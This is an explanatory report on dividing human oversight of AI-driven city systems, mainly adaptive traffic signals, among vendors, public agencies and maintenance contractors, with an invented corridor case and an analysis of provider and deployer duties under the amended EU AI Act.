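# How oversight of AI in city infrastructure is divided among vendors, public agencies and contractors

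## Who runs an AI-controlled city system, and what has to be overseen?

Cities use artificial intelligence (AI) to time traffic signals, balance power and water networks, and detect violations such as unpaid parking. Usually one or more companies build such a system, a purchasing office signs the contract, the staff of a different public body run it, and another company maintains the equipment. Each may hold some part of *human oversight*, which is the ability of assigned people to understand, monitor, correct, override and stop an AI system.

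The European Union's AI Act assigns its main duties to two roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. For a set of traffic signals, the provider would most naturally be the software company, and the deployer would be the transport agency that runs the signals. It is less clear where the repair firm and the purchasing office fit, and whether duties that fall on one deployer reach everyone whose work affects how the system behaves.

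### How adaptive signal control works

At every signalled junction, a controller, which is a small weatherproof computer in a roadside cabinet, switches the lights. It usually follows a schedule. Engineers set a cycle length, give each traffic movement a share of the cycle, and program the controller to change timing plans at set hours, according to a guide by the Mid-America Regional Council (2023), a planning body for the Kansas City area. *Adaptive signal control* is software that changes this timing in response to measured traffic. Products differ considerably, but according to the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), an American engineering reference, they all share a basic structure: detectors collect information, software calculates timings, and the system applies them.

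Metal-sensing loops in the road surface, radar units or cameras first detect vehicles on each approach, and people on foot usually press a button. With a camera, a technician draws detection zones on the image. A processor compares successive frames, sometimes with machine learning, and signals the controller when something enters a zone. The National Academies' *Leveraging Existing Traffic Signal Assets to Obtain Quality Traffic Counts* (2025) describes this method. Because the zones are fixed to the image, if the camera turns by a few degrees, every zone covers a different patch of ground until someone redraws it.

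The software then estimates demand. Detectors at the stop line show how much of the green time traffic is using, and detectors further back show how long the queue is and when the next group of vehicles will arrive. In most systems the estimate lags behind actual traffic by one or more signal cycles.

The software calculates new green times from the estimate. Some systems consider only times close to the current setting, so that a brief oddity in the traffic does not disrupt the junction. If a green lasts 15 seconds, for example, the next might last between 10 and 20. Other systems re-plan continually. They might evaluate hundreds of options for the next 60 seconds, carry out the first 5 seconds of the best one, and start again. One AI-based controller, in service since August 2025, simulates traffic up to ten times a second and picks from a list of allowable signal plans, according to the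 U.S. Department of Transportation (2026).

People decide in advance the shortest and longest green light for each traffic movement, the crossing time for pedestrians, and which settings the software may not change. Some systems also let an agency omit the crossing time when the detectors register nobody on foot, so a pedestrian the detectors miss may not get time to cross.

The last step is the command to the roadside controller. Some adaptive systems download new settings to the controller and leave it to apply them. Others override the controller from moment to moment by holding a green light, cutting it off, or supplying or withholding the signal that someone is waiting.

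Pedestrian detection can feed into the same process. NoTraffic's *How Adaptive Pedestrian Protection Improves Safety Without Adding Delay* describes a product in which the agency draws a zone around the crossing, sensors detect anyone still inside it, and the controller extends the pedestrian time according to the agency's policy. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* describes a trial of thermal cameras and adaptive lights at Manly in Sydney, where ferries and buses can raise the number of people at one junction from a dozen to more than a thousand within minutes. It reports that the trial cut the number of people stepping out on the flashing red signal by 34 per cent.

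The *conflict monitor*, or malfunction management unit, is hardware in the signal cabinet that takes no part in timing the signals. If it detects an unsafe condition, such as green for two conflicting movements at once, it overrides the controller and sets all the signals flashing. California requires both a conflict monitor and a manual switch that starts the flashing, and under Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) the flashing must continue even if a technician removes the controller. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red on every approach when a malfunction triggers the flashing. The monitor is a strong safeguard because it works without the adaptive software, the vendor or human supervision, but it is also a narrow one. It would not detect a crossing time that is within the rules but too short for the people crossing, because that produces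 no conflicting greens.

### The organisations, and how a city obtains AI

A *vendor* is a company that sells the AI system or a part of it. Whether a vendor is also a "provider" is a legal question with its own test. The *procuring agency* is the public office that buys the system and holds the contract. It is often separate from the *operating agency*, the public body whose staff run the system day to day. A *maintenance contractor* is a company that the city pays to keep equipment or software working after installation. Walker (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When Public Sector AI Goes Wrong?*, adds the makers of underlying AI models and the firms that integrate the parts, and remarks that all of them can blame each other when something fails.

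An ordinary AI traffic system can involve several organisations. In September 2026 the City of West Allis, Wisconsin, announced that it had installed AI-based detection and signal timing at twelve junctions on one avenue to handle traffic displaced by the reconstruction of a nearby freeway. The city owns the system, and the state transport department contributed about $770,000. TAPCO managed the project and acted as local vendor, NoTraffic supplied the detectors and the optimisation software, and Outdoor Lighting Construction Company was the prime contractor. The announcement names none of these five organisations as responsible for maintaining the sensors, though a press release would not usually cover that. The City of Bellevue, Washington, listed six partners in a pilot that fed pedestrian detection into its adaptive signals.

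How much control city staff have depends partly on how the city came by the AI. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI, and their accounts yield three routes:

- The city buys a service from a commercial supplier, and the service may include AI. Its control lies mainly in the conditions of purchase.
- The city hands the carrying out of a policy to a third party, usually a non-profit body with a subsidy. It has less control, though it can attach conditions on technology to the subsidy.
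- The city develops the system in-house, owns it completely and can change it at will.

The interviews covered only seventeen people in one city, and real projects mix the routes. One interviewee described a system with some parts outsourced and others built by the city. Still, the interviews show that the city remains responsible for carrying out the law under all three routes, while its practical power to inspect and change the system varies a great deal. Tenders typically run for three years, so if officials decide halfway through that a supplier should be more open about its technology, they may have to wait for the next tender.

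In Amsterdam, a contractor handles the human review of parking violations. Cars with cameras read number plates, and software checks them against a national parking register. If no payment follows within five minutes, an inspector employed by the company that operates the system for the city looks at four photographs to see whether, for example, the driver was unloading. The municipal tax authority then sends any fine.

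### What there is to oversee

Oversight divides into *oversight tasks*, separable pieces of work that different people can do. Fehon, Krueger and colleagues (2012), in *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*, take American agencies through many of them as questions to settle before a purchase. For traffic signals the main tasks, and what a person needs in order to do them, are these:

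| Oversight task | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives and limits | Permission to change parameters in the control software | Traffic engineering, and the city's policy on whose waiting time matters most |
| Watching performance | Live status, detector readings, and some independent view of the street | What normal traffic looks like at each junction |
| Overriding or stopping | Operator rights in the control room, or a key to the cabinet | When adaptive timing is doing harm, and which stored plan can safely replace it |
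| Approving updates | Advance notice from the vendor, and a test system | What the update changes and what else it might affect |
| Maintaining sensors | The pole, the cabinet and the detector's set-up screen | Where each detection zone should lie on the road |
| Keeping logs | Storage for timings, detections, alarms and changes of settings | Which records a later inquiry will need, and for how long |
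| Reporting incidents | Alarms, and a contact at each organisation | What counts as an incident and who must hear of it |
| Answering residents | The complaint and the logs for that junction, side by side | Enough about the system to connect a complaint with a fault |

Few people have everything in one row of the table, let alone in all eight. The Mid-America Regional Council notes that the engineering judgement behind many signal settings may come from the owning agency's contractors and consultants, even though setting the limits looks like the operating agency's job. An agency also has to arrange access. Fehon and colleagues advise it to require assignable permission levels, so that an operator can change parameters, other staff can only read reports, and a neighbouring authority can perhaps step in under defined circumstances.

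Monitoring performance involves two tasks, and the easier one can take attention away from the other. Fehon and colleagues distinguish checking whether the system is optimising its own objective from checking whether its effect on traffic meets the agency's aims. Software that minimises vehicle delay can fully meet its own objective while pedestrians wait longer. In West Allis, the city reported that average delay fell from 23.6 to 17.6 seconds per vehicle and that red-light running fell by 7.4 per cent. These results are useful, but they include no figure for pedestrians, so they could not reveal a problem at a crossing.

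Adaptive signals still need oversight once they are running well. The National Academies warn agencies never to treat adaptive control as a "set-and-forget" system, and recommend frequent review of the software's decisions by experienced staff or by outside consultants and vendors. Fehon and colleagues reported in 2012 that agencies had switched off a significant number of adaptive systems over two decades, well before the end of their useful life, because they lacked the resources or skill to run them or had never aligned the systems' objectives with their own.

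An operator who distrusts the adaptive timing can force the junctions back to stored plans, but only if someone has prepared those plans. An operator must also be on duty to make the switch, so the ability to stop the system depends partly on staffing hours. For updates, engineers need a development server, separate from the live signals, where they can test a new version first.

Sensors need the most physical work. In *Performance Evaluation of Different Detection Technologies for Signalized Intersections in Minnesota* (Grossman, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), signal operators report that wind, snow and rain cause most failures of camera and radar detectors. During the cold winter of 2021, the state had to put several junctions on *recall*, a fallback in which the controller serves movements in every cycle whether or not a detector registers anyone. The researchers consider undiscovered failures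 a safety hazard and recommend checking detectors every year and after each major storm. They also favour central monitoring, which lets staff adjust a camera's tilt and zoom from the office, though it can also let people in two organisations move the same camera.

Even working cameras detect people less reliably than cars. In validation tests reported by the National Academies, video counts of motor traffic had average errors of 1.4 to 33.7 per cent, depending on vendor, model and junction. For pedestrians and cyclists, the range was 3.6 to 93.7 per cent, and most systems undercounted them. These figures probably overstate the problem at crossings, because a signal controller may only need to detect that someone is there, which is easier than counting. But a low pedestrian count is still weak evidence that nobody is waiting at the kerb.

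Failures that raise no alarm matter most for oversight. *Camera Scene Contrast* (2024), a bulletin from the vendor Cubic to traffic engineers, technicians and distributors, describes a camera that could stop detecting vehicles when snow or something similar changed the contrast of the scene. The system still treated detection as normal, so it did not switch to recall. Cubic found the fault and offered a patch that makes the switch automatically, but customers still had to read the bulletin and install the patch.

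Staff can use a log of signal times and detections to check a complaint after the event, such as a driver's claim to have sat at a red light for half an hour. But the log leaves out anything the detector missed, such as a pedestrian the camera failed to pick up. Staff may also miss alarms, because some adaptive systems show them only to an operator who has logged in, while others send them out at once.

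Residents remain a source of independent evidence if their reports reach someone who can use them. Civil servants in Amsterdam told Alfrink and colleagues that the departments carrying out a policy should answer questions about its technology. In practice, some development teams were answering citizens' emails themselves. The civil servants also thought that monitoring and maintenance got too little attention once a system had left the pilot stage.

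### An invented example: the forty-junction corridor

The following case is invented. A city uses adaptive signal control at 40 junctions along one main road. Vendor A supplied the control software and vendor B the camera detection. The city's procurement office holds a contract with each vendor and a third with a maintenance contractor. The transport agency operates the signals from its control room.

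At one junction, the pedestrian signal across the main road comes on in every cycle. It gives people at least 20 seconds to cross, which is enough for a brisk walker, and the software extends this to up to 32 seconds when vendor B's camera detects people waiting. A storm breaks the camera. The maintenance contractor fits a new one the next morning and checks only that it sends a picture. The new camera points slightly to one side, so its detection zone now covers a strip of grass beside the kerb instead of the kerb itself.

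From then on the camera misses the people who wait there. Vendor A's software receives a count of zero, which is normal for a quiet crossing, and keeps the crossing time at 20 seconds, so slower walkers are still in the road when it runs out.

Every screen shows normal operation. The camera is online, the timings are within the agency's limits, and the conflict monitor detects no conflicting greens. The log shows nobody waiting in cycle after cycle. Vehicle delay has fallen slightly because drivers have gained time that pedestrians lost.

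It was unclear whose task it was to notice that the crossing's pedestrian count had dropped to zero after the camera was replaced. The contractor's technician knew that the camera was new but had no figures on how many people usually cross. Vendor B's engineers could have spotted a busy crossing dropping to zero on the day of a repair, but nobody had arranged for them to receive the counts. Vendor A's staff could see the zero but had no camera picture to compare it with. The control room had both the count and the picture, but on different screens, and had 39 other junctions to watch. The procurement office could have required in the maintenance contract that someone test the detection from the kerb after every camera replacement. A resident who did notice rang the city's general number and complained about the lights.

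## What does the EU AI Act require of the vendor, the city and the contractor?

Most duties in the AI Act concern *high-risk AI systems*, those in the categories listed in the Act's annexes. Annex III, the most important list for cities, includes some safety-related AI in road traffic and in water and energy supply. Suppose for now that the signal software on the forty-junction corridor qualifies as high-risk.

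The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It kept the basic split between provider and deployer, but rewrote parts of Article 25, on responsibilities along the supply chain, and moved the start of the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Most of these duties therefore do not yet bind anyone on the corridor.

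### The provider designs for oversight, the deployer supplies the people

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

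The provider can build oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Vendor A, which supplied the corridor's control software, could program an alarm for any crossing where the pedestrian count suddenly drops to zero, or it could use the manual to tell staff to compare the counts with the camera pictures once a week. Either might satisfy Article 14, which requires only that measures be appropriate and proportionate. But the weekly comparison would add work for control room staff who already watch forty junctions.

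The manual has legal weight. Under Article 13 every high-risk system must come with *instructions for use*, which cover its accuracy, the circumstances likely to reduce that accuracy, the oversight measures, and the maintenance it needs and how often. Deployers must then take appropriate measures to use the system in accordance with those instructions. That is the first duty in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text on deployers. The others that matter most here are these:

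- The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions.
- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- If it has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

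An operator who can see a fault but needs another department's permission to switch to stored timing plans arguably lacks the "authority" that Article 26 requires. The article refers only to "natural persons", so the people assigned to oversight need not be the deployer's employees. An agency could give the work to a contractor's staff, but it would still have to make sure that they were competent.

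To the extent that deployers control a system's *input data*, they must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Input data includes whatever the system picks up directly from its surroundings. The misaligned camera on the corridor supplies data about the wrong place. The transport agency controls where the camera points, through the contractor whose technician fitted it. If the agency is the deployer, it has probably breached this duty.

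The Act therefore makes somebody responsible for the fault, but it does less to ensure that anyone finds it. Article 26 doesn't require a test of the detector after a repair, and the general duty to monitor depends on the vendor's instructions, so much of the city's legal duty depends on how well the vendor writes them. If the instructions require a test from the kerb after every camera replacement, the agency must arrange one, and the maintenance contract should assign it to the contractor. If they require only a check that the camera sends a picture, the technician followed them.

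Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most Annex III systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe the body's arrangements for human oversight and complaints, so it might have exposed the problem, but systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A city could still choose to record who watches the crossings and who handles complaints.

### Which public office is the deployer?

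A deployer is whoever uses the system "under its authority", which on the corridor best describes the transport agency. Its staff watch the signals, set the limits on timing and can force the junctions back to stored plans. The procurement office chose the vendors and can enforce the contracts, but it does not use the system.

Who counts as the deployer depends largely on how the city is organised. If the transport agency and the procurement office belong to a single municipality, the municipality as a whole may be the deployer. The missing test in the maintenance contract is then the municipality's failure, whichever office drafted the contract. If the transport agency is a separate legal body, it is more likely to be the deployer, and the procurement office may have no role under the Act, even though only that office can change the contract. The Act's definition of a deployer mentions both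 legal persons and agencies, so its wording could support either answer.

The answer could decide whether the resident's complaint counts. A call to the city's general number reaches the municipality, which might then have "reason to consider" the crossing dangerous, but a separate transport agency would still not know about the complaint.

A contractor like the one that runs Amsterdam's parking checks seems to be working under the city's authority, not its own, if it follows the city's rules and cannot change them. Article 4, on *AI literacy* (knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly), supports that reading. It requires deployers to support the literacy of their staff and of others who operate or use a system on their behalf, which implies that someone can operate a system without being its deployer. A contractor that could choose the timing plans and decide when to switch off the adaptive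 control would be harder to classify and might itself be a deployer.

Nothing in the Act's definition of a deployer prevents a system from having two. If a regional traffic centre took over the corridor at night and set its own limits on the timing, the centre and the city agency would each be using the same system under their own authority. The idea of multiple deployers also appears in Article 60, which allows a provider to work with "one or more deployers" on real-world testing.

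But Article 26 contains no rule for dividing the work between the city agency and the regional centre. Its duties on logs and input data cover only what each deployer controls, so those are partly divided already. The other duties are not, so each body would have to assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend its use when necessary. If only the regional centre had the access rights to restore the stored plans, the city agency would have a duty it could not carry out alone. Neither would have to warn the other before changing a setting, and they would not have to agree who monitors what. EU data protection law does require such an agreement between *joint controllers*, organisations that decide together how to use personal data.

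One advantage of the overlap is that neither body can defend itself by saying it thought the other was watching, because both owe the whole duty. This helps a regulator after an accident more than it protects pedestrians beforehand.

### Monitoring and incident reports

After the sale, Article 72 still requires the provider to run *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to spot any need for corrective or preventive action. The deployer must pass on information "where relevant". If vendor B is a provider, its monitoring plan would be the natural place to arrange for its engineers to receive the corridor's pedestrian counts. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the main rules start.

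The provider must design the system to log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log stored only on the maintenance contractor's server could fall outside both duties. The most useful record in this case may be the technician's job sheet, which shows that the camera was new on the morning the count fell to zero. The duty to keep logs would not cover the job sheet, because it is not an automatically generated log.

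Heavier duties begin with a *serious incident*. The term covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text on reporting, the provider must notify the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or probably did. The latest dates run from the moment when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

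- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a *widespread infringement*, which harms people's collective interests across several member states;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious incidents.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the deployer instead.

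The two-day deadline may rarely apply to street incidents. If a bad update set all forty junctions flashing red for an afternoon, the disruption would be serious but hard to call irreversible, because traffic would recover.

If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties. The Commission's draft guidance would apply this exception to critical infrastructure under NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, according to *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Providers would then report other incidents through the channels for that sector. However, the exception depends on the *provider's* duties. A transport agency might have to report under NIS 2 while the company that sold it the signal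 software does not, and on a literal reading that company would still have to make the full AI Act report.

None of this has started for the crossing. There is probably no serious incident until a pedestrian is seriously harmed. The duty to suspend a dangerous system could apply earlier, if the responsible office knew of the danger.

Suppose a driver then kills someone there. The police tell the city, the city must immediately tell the provider, and the provider must investigate. The provider must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. That restriction does not apply to the maintenance contractor, whose technician might straighten the camera the next morning and unintentionally remove the main evidence.

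### When does the maintenance contractor acquire a role?

The Act's term *operator* covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that only repairs equipment for the city is none of these. It must do what its contract with the city requires, but the Act gives it no oversight duties of its own.

The contractor may, however, be a *distributor* if it supplies a new camera with detection software inside and that product is a high-risk AI system in its own right. It would then have to check for the CE marking, the maker's declaration of conformity and the instructions before supplying the camera. These checks cover the product and its papers, so they would not include where the camera points after installation.

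The other route is Article 25, under which "any distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party" can become the provider. One way is to make a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A contractor that does this goes from having no role under the Act to having all of a provider's duties, including a quality management system, technical documentation and a *conformity assessment*, the process of showing that the system meets the requirements.

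Replacing a broken camera should fall well short of a substantial modification. Any sensible provider expects cameras to fail, and the instructions should cover replacement, so a swap for the same model is a foreseen change. In this case, though, the technician left the new camera pointing at grass, which nobody had planned and which affects accuracy, one of the technical requirements. Read very literally, the definition might make that mistake a substantial modification and the repair company a provider. That reading is unlikely, since it would require a conformity assessment from a company that only needs to go back and turn the camera. Installing a different type of sensor or different detection software would more plausibly count as a substantial modification.

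Suppose the camera often misses wheelchair users, so the contractor retrains the detection model on local footage to find more of them. If vendor B planned for local retraining, assessed it in advance and described it in the instructions, the change was foreseen and vendor B remains the provider. If the contractor retrains the model on its own initiative, the change was not foreseen and it alters how accurately the system detects people. The contractor has then probably become a provider, even if the new model is better, because the definition covers any change by which compliance is "affected", not only changes that make it worse.

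It is less clear how Article 25 applies if the transport agency orders the work and the contractor carries it out, because the article covers whoever "makes" the modification, which could describe either of them. There is also no set amount of retraining that triggers the article. For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission assumes a significant change when someone modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. That test isn't designed for a small detector on a pole, where a few hours of retraining could change which pedestrians it detects.

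If vendor B retrains its own model, no new company takes over the role.

### What the companies must share under Article 25

Under the same article, an organization also becomes a provider if it puts a new name or trademark on a high-risk system, though the companies may allocate the duties differently by contract. The same applies if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, a city that repurposes shopper-counting software to decide how long a pedestrian signal lasts could be both a provider and a deployer.

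After any of these changes, the earlier provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it has to help its successor. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an official version that marks the amended passages, lists what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient for the new provider to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
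- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The original article already required cooperation, but the 2026 amendment added this specific list. That would matter a great deal to a repair company that had retrained vendor B's detector and had to show that it was safe. The company could ask which weather conditions cause missed detections and request access to test the model. The handover must still respect vendor B's trade secrets, and the article does not specify how much a vendor may withhold to protect them.

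An earlier provider can avoid the handover if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exception helps the company that sells the shop-counting software. It should not help vendor B if its detector was high-risk from the start, because then the contractor did not make it high-risk.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for use in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplied items. It also made breaches of the handover and agreement duties subject to fines, but the new provision names only "providers and operators". A supplier of plain camera housings may be neither. If so,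 it would still need the agreement but would not face that fine.

Vendors A and B on the corridor each have a contract with the procurement office but none with each other. If vendor A is the provider of a high-risk system that uses vendor B's detection, this duty requires the two to have a written agreement. They could use it to settle who investigates when a count drops to zero. The city may instead be the provider of the combined system, if it had the two products joined together and put the result into service under its own name. It would then need an agreement with each vendor and would also have to meet the provider's design duties.

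Article 25(4) may not cover the maintenance contractor. Repairing a detector is a service, but the article requires services to be "used or integrated" in the system, and the agreement it calls for is meant to help the provider comply. This fits a company that labels training images for vendor B better than one that the city hires to maintain detectors. The wording leaves room for argument, particularly where a vendor relies on the contractor's measurements to keep its detector calibrated.

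Articles 25 and 26 do not require a similar written agreement between provider and deployer, or between deployer and contractor. The links that these and related articles do create are uneven:

| Parties | What the Act requires them to share |
|---|---|
| Component supplier and provider | A written agreement on information, access and help |
| Earlier provider and new provider | Documentation, known failure modes and access for testing |
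| Provider and deployer | Instructions for use and notice of corrective action in one direction; monitoring information, risks and serious incidents in the other |
| Two deployers of one system | No specific rule |
| Deployer and maintenance contractor | No rule on exchanging information; the deployer must support the AI literacy of people who operate or use the system on its behalf |

The duty in the last row requires little even where it applies. A technician who replaces cameras may not count as operating or using the AI system, and since the 2026 amendment the deployer does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of AI literacy. The Act also allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act's implementation, to publish voluntary model contract terms. These are for providers and their suppliers, so a city drafting a maintenance contract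 would have to adapt them.

The Act does not prescribe what a maintenance contract must contain, and it may not need to. A city that pays a contractor already has a contract with it, and can demand a kerbside test even if the Act doesn't require one. The provider and its component supplier may have no contract, as on the corridor, so legislators have more reason to require one. But a city's contract may still not cover the right things.

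### When the rules start, and what is still missing

The main high-risk rules, including Articles 14, 25 and 26, apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter, so on paper the provider's monitoring and reporting duties have applied since August 2026. But these duties cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so the two articles are unlikely to have much effect on city infrastructure before December 2027.

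In general, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But if the system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The corridor's transport agency is a public authority, so its existing signals must comply by that date at the latest.

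Under the amendment's introductory notes, the exemption applies to a type and model rather than to each unit. If a vendor lawfully sold the first unit of a signal system in the EU in 2026, a city could buy another with an unchanged design in 2029, and the main requirements would not apply until August 2030. Retraining the detectors in 2028 could make the requirements apply sooner if it amounted to a significant design change. This gives vendors a reason not to update an old model, even one that fails to detect wheelchair users.

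The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

The Commission has also not yet issued the guidelines it promised on two of the harder questions, responsibilities along the value chain and substantial modification. Both are on its list of planned documents, which the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces. The AI Office was still working on them in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026)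 cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later documents.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft of the value-chain guidelines. The amendment added the deployer's duties in Article 26 to what the Commission's guidance must cover, alongside the supply-chain rules in Article 25. It also requires the Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. The guidelines would be an obvious place to explain what two deployers of the same system should do, and whether a contractor that retrains a detector on a city's orders becomes its provider.

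## Which city systems do those rules reach?

The corridor's vendors and transport agency owe those duties only if the signal software is high-risk. For most city infrastructure, that depends on point 2 of Annex III, which covers AI systems intended as *safety components* in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

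Other city AI is high-risk because it is part of a product with its own EU safety rules, such as a cable car. A lot of city AI is not high-risk. For example, point 2 does not cover Amsterdam's parking checks, because the wrong fines they can produce do not endanger anyone's safety.

The most detailed guide to point 2 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, point 2 covers a system only if it has a direct safety function and its user is a *critical entity*, an operator of essential services that a member state has formally identified under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

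The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. Business groups complained that the draft left legal uncertainty and could classify too many systems as high-risk (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). The Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, but does not appear to have published one as of early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though it expects national regulators to follow the Commission's reading.

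### What counts as a safety function

The European Commission first asks whether the AI itself directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity by preventing, controlling or reducing risks that could injure people or damage property. Qualifying functions range from detecting danger to triggering a safe stop or supervising another safety system. Software that only informs staff, organises work or makes the infrastructure more efficient does not qualify, and neither does software used solely for cybersecurity.

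Under the draft, whether AI for traffic signals is high-risk depends mainly on whether it changes the lights. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the signals accordingly is high-risk. An analytics platform that studies the same live data to improve traffic flow is not, because it does not directly trigger any change on the street.

Vendor A's software is high-risk because it sets the green times on the corridor. Vendor B's camera detection doesn't change the signals by itself, but it would probably count as part of the high-risk system because its pedestrian count feeds straight into the crossing time. The Commission would assess linked AI systems as a whole when companies configure them for a use listed in Annex III, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts.

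The draft gives examples for each sector, which the European Commission does not regard as exhaustive. These are the ones most relevant to cities:

| Sector | High-risk if the user is a critical entity | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; recognising heavy objects on vulnerable bridges; live translation between a control centre and drivers | Traffic-flow analytics; predictive maintenance as one safety measure among several |
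| Water | Monitoring water pressure; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can detect problems but not act on them |
| Electricity | Guarding the perimeter with cameras and radar; detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning operators of likely outages; detecting anomalies for an operator to check |

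### Where the draft conflicts with itself

Some of these examples are hard to tell apart. In the electricity sector, AI that detects anomalies in grid data is listed as both high-risk and not high-risk. It is high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, but not when it flags anomalies for an operator to check and may help improve the grid later. A vendor could describe a single product either way. The perimeter camera example is also puzzling, because the European Commission excludes components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties, and perimeter cameras are usually meant to keep intruders out.

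Maintenance software raises a similar problem. Under paragraph 184(b), AI that detects a need for maintenance is a safety component if skipping the work could directly lead to physical harm. The paragraph gives the example of AI that detects worn parts. Yet the road examples exclude predictive maintenance, on the grounds that it is only one precaution among several and the road system can function without it.

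The two passages are compatible if what matters is how many other safeguards would catch the worn part. Suppose the corridor gets a tool that predicts when camera mounts are working loose. While technicians also inspect every mount once a year, the tool is an extra precaution. If the city cancels the inspections, the tool is the only safeguard left, and 184(b) seems to apply. But the vendor has to classify its product before selling it, and may never hear about the cancelled inspections.

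In the draft, the Commission also draws opposite conclusions from the fact that a system can function without the AI. It excludes traffic analytics partly for this reason, but treats the same fact as a sign that the AI that recognises heavy objects on bridges is a safety component, and compares that AI to an emergency button.

Under paragraph 186, assessors are to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Traffic signals have the conflict monitor and usually some stored timing plans. The Commission's examples suggest that these backups do not take a vendor's software out of point 2, although a vendor could argue that they do. The examples include light-adjusting AI without mentioning any backup. For one such system, the listed dangers include collisions between crossing streams of traffic, which a conflict monitor helps to prevent.

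It would make more sense to count a backup as protection only against the harms it can stop. Neither the conflict monitor nor the stored plans would have caught the short crossing time on the corridor.

Human review makes the line even less clear. The Commission says that a provider cannot lower a system's classification simply by requiring human involvement. But some electricity systems are excluded partly because a person acts on their output. One of them warns the grid control centre of a likely outage, and the operator decides whether to switch loads. If vendor A redesigned its software to propose each timing plan for an operator to approve, the software would no longer change the lights by itself. It might then fall outside the draft's safety test, even though an operator watching forty junctions would probably approve almost every plan.

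### The law changed after the draft

The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus seven weeks after the Commission published the draft. Under the EU's amended definition, a component can qualify if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The second condition is broader than the draft, which requires one of the listed safety functions.

The new definition also leaves out the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Physical integrity is more relevant to a bridge than to a pedestrian crossing, where a car can hit someone without damaging the signals.

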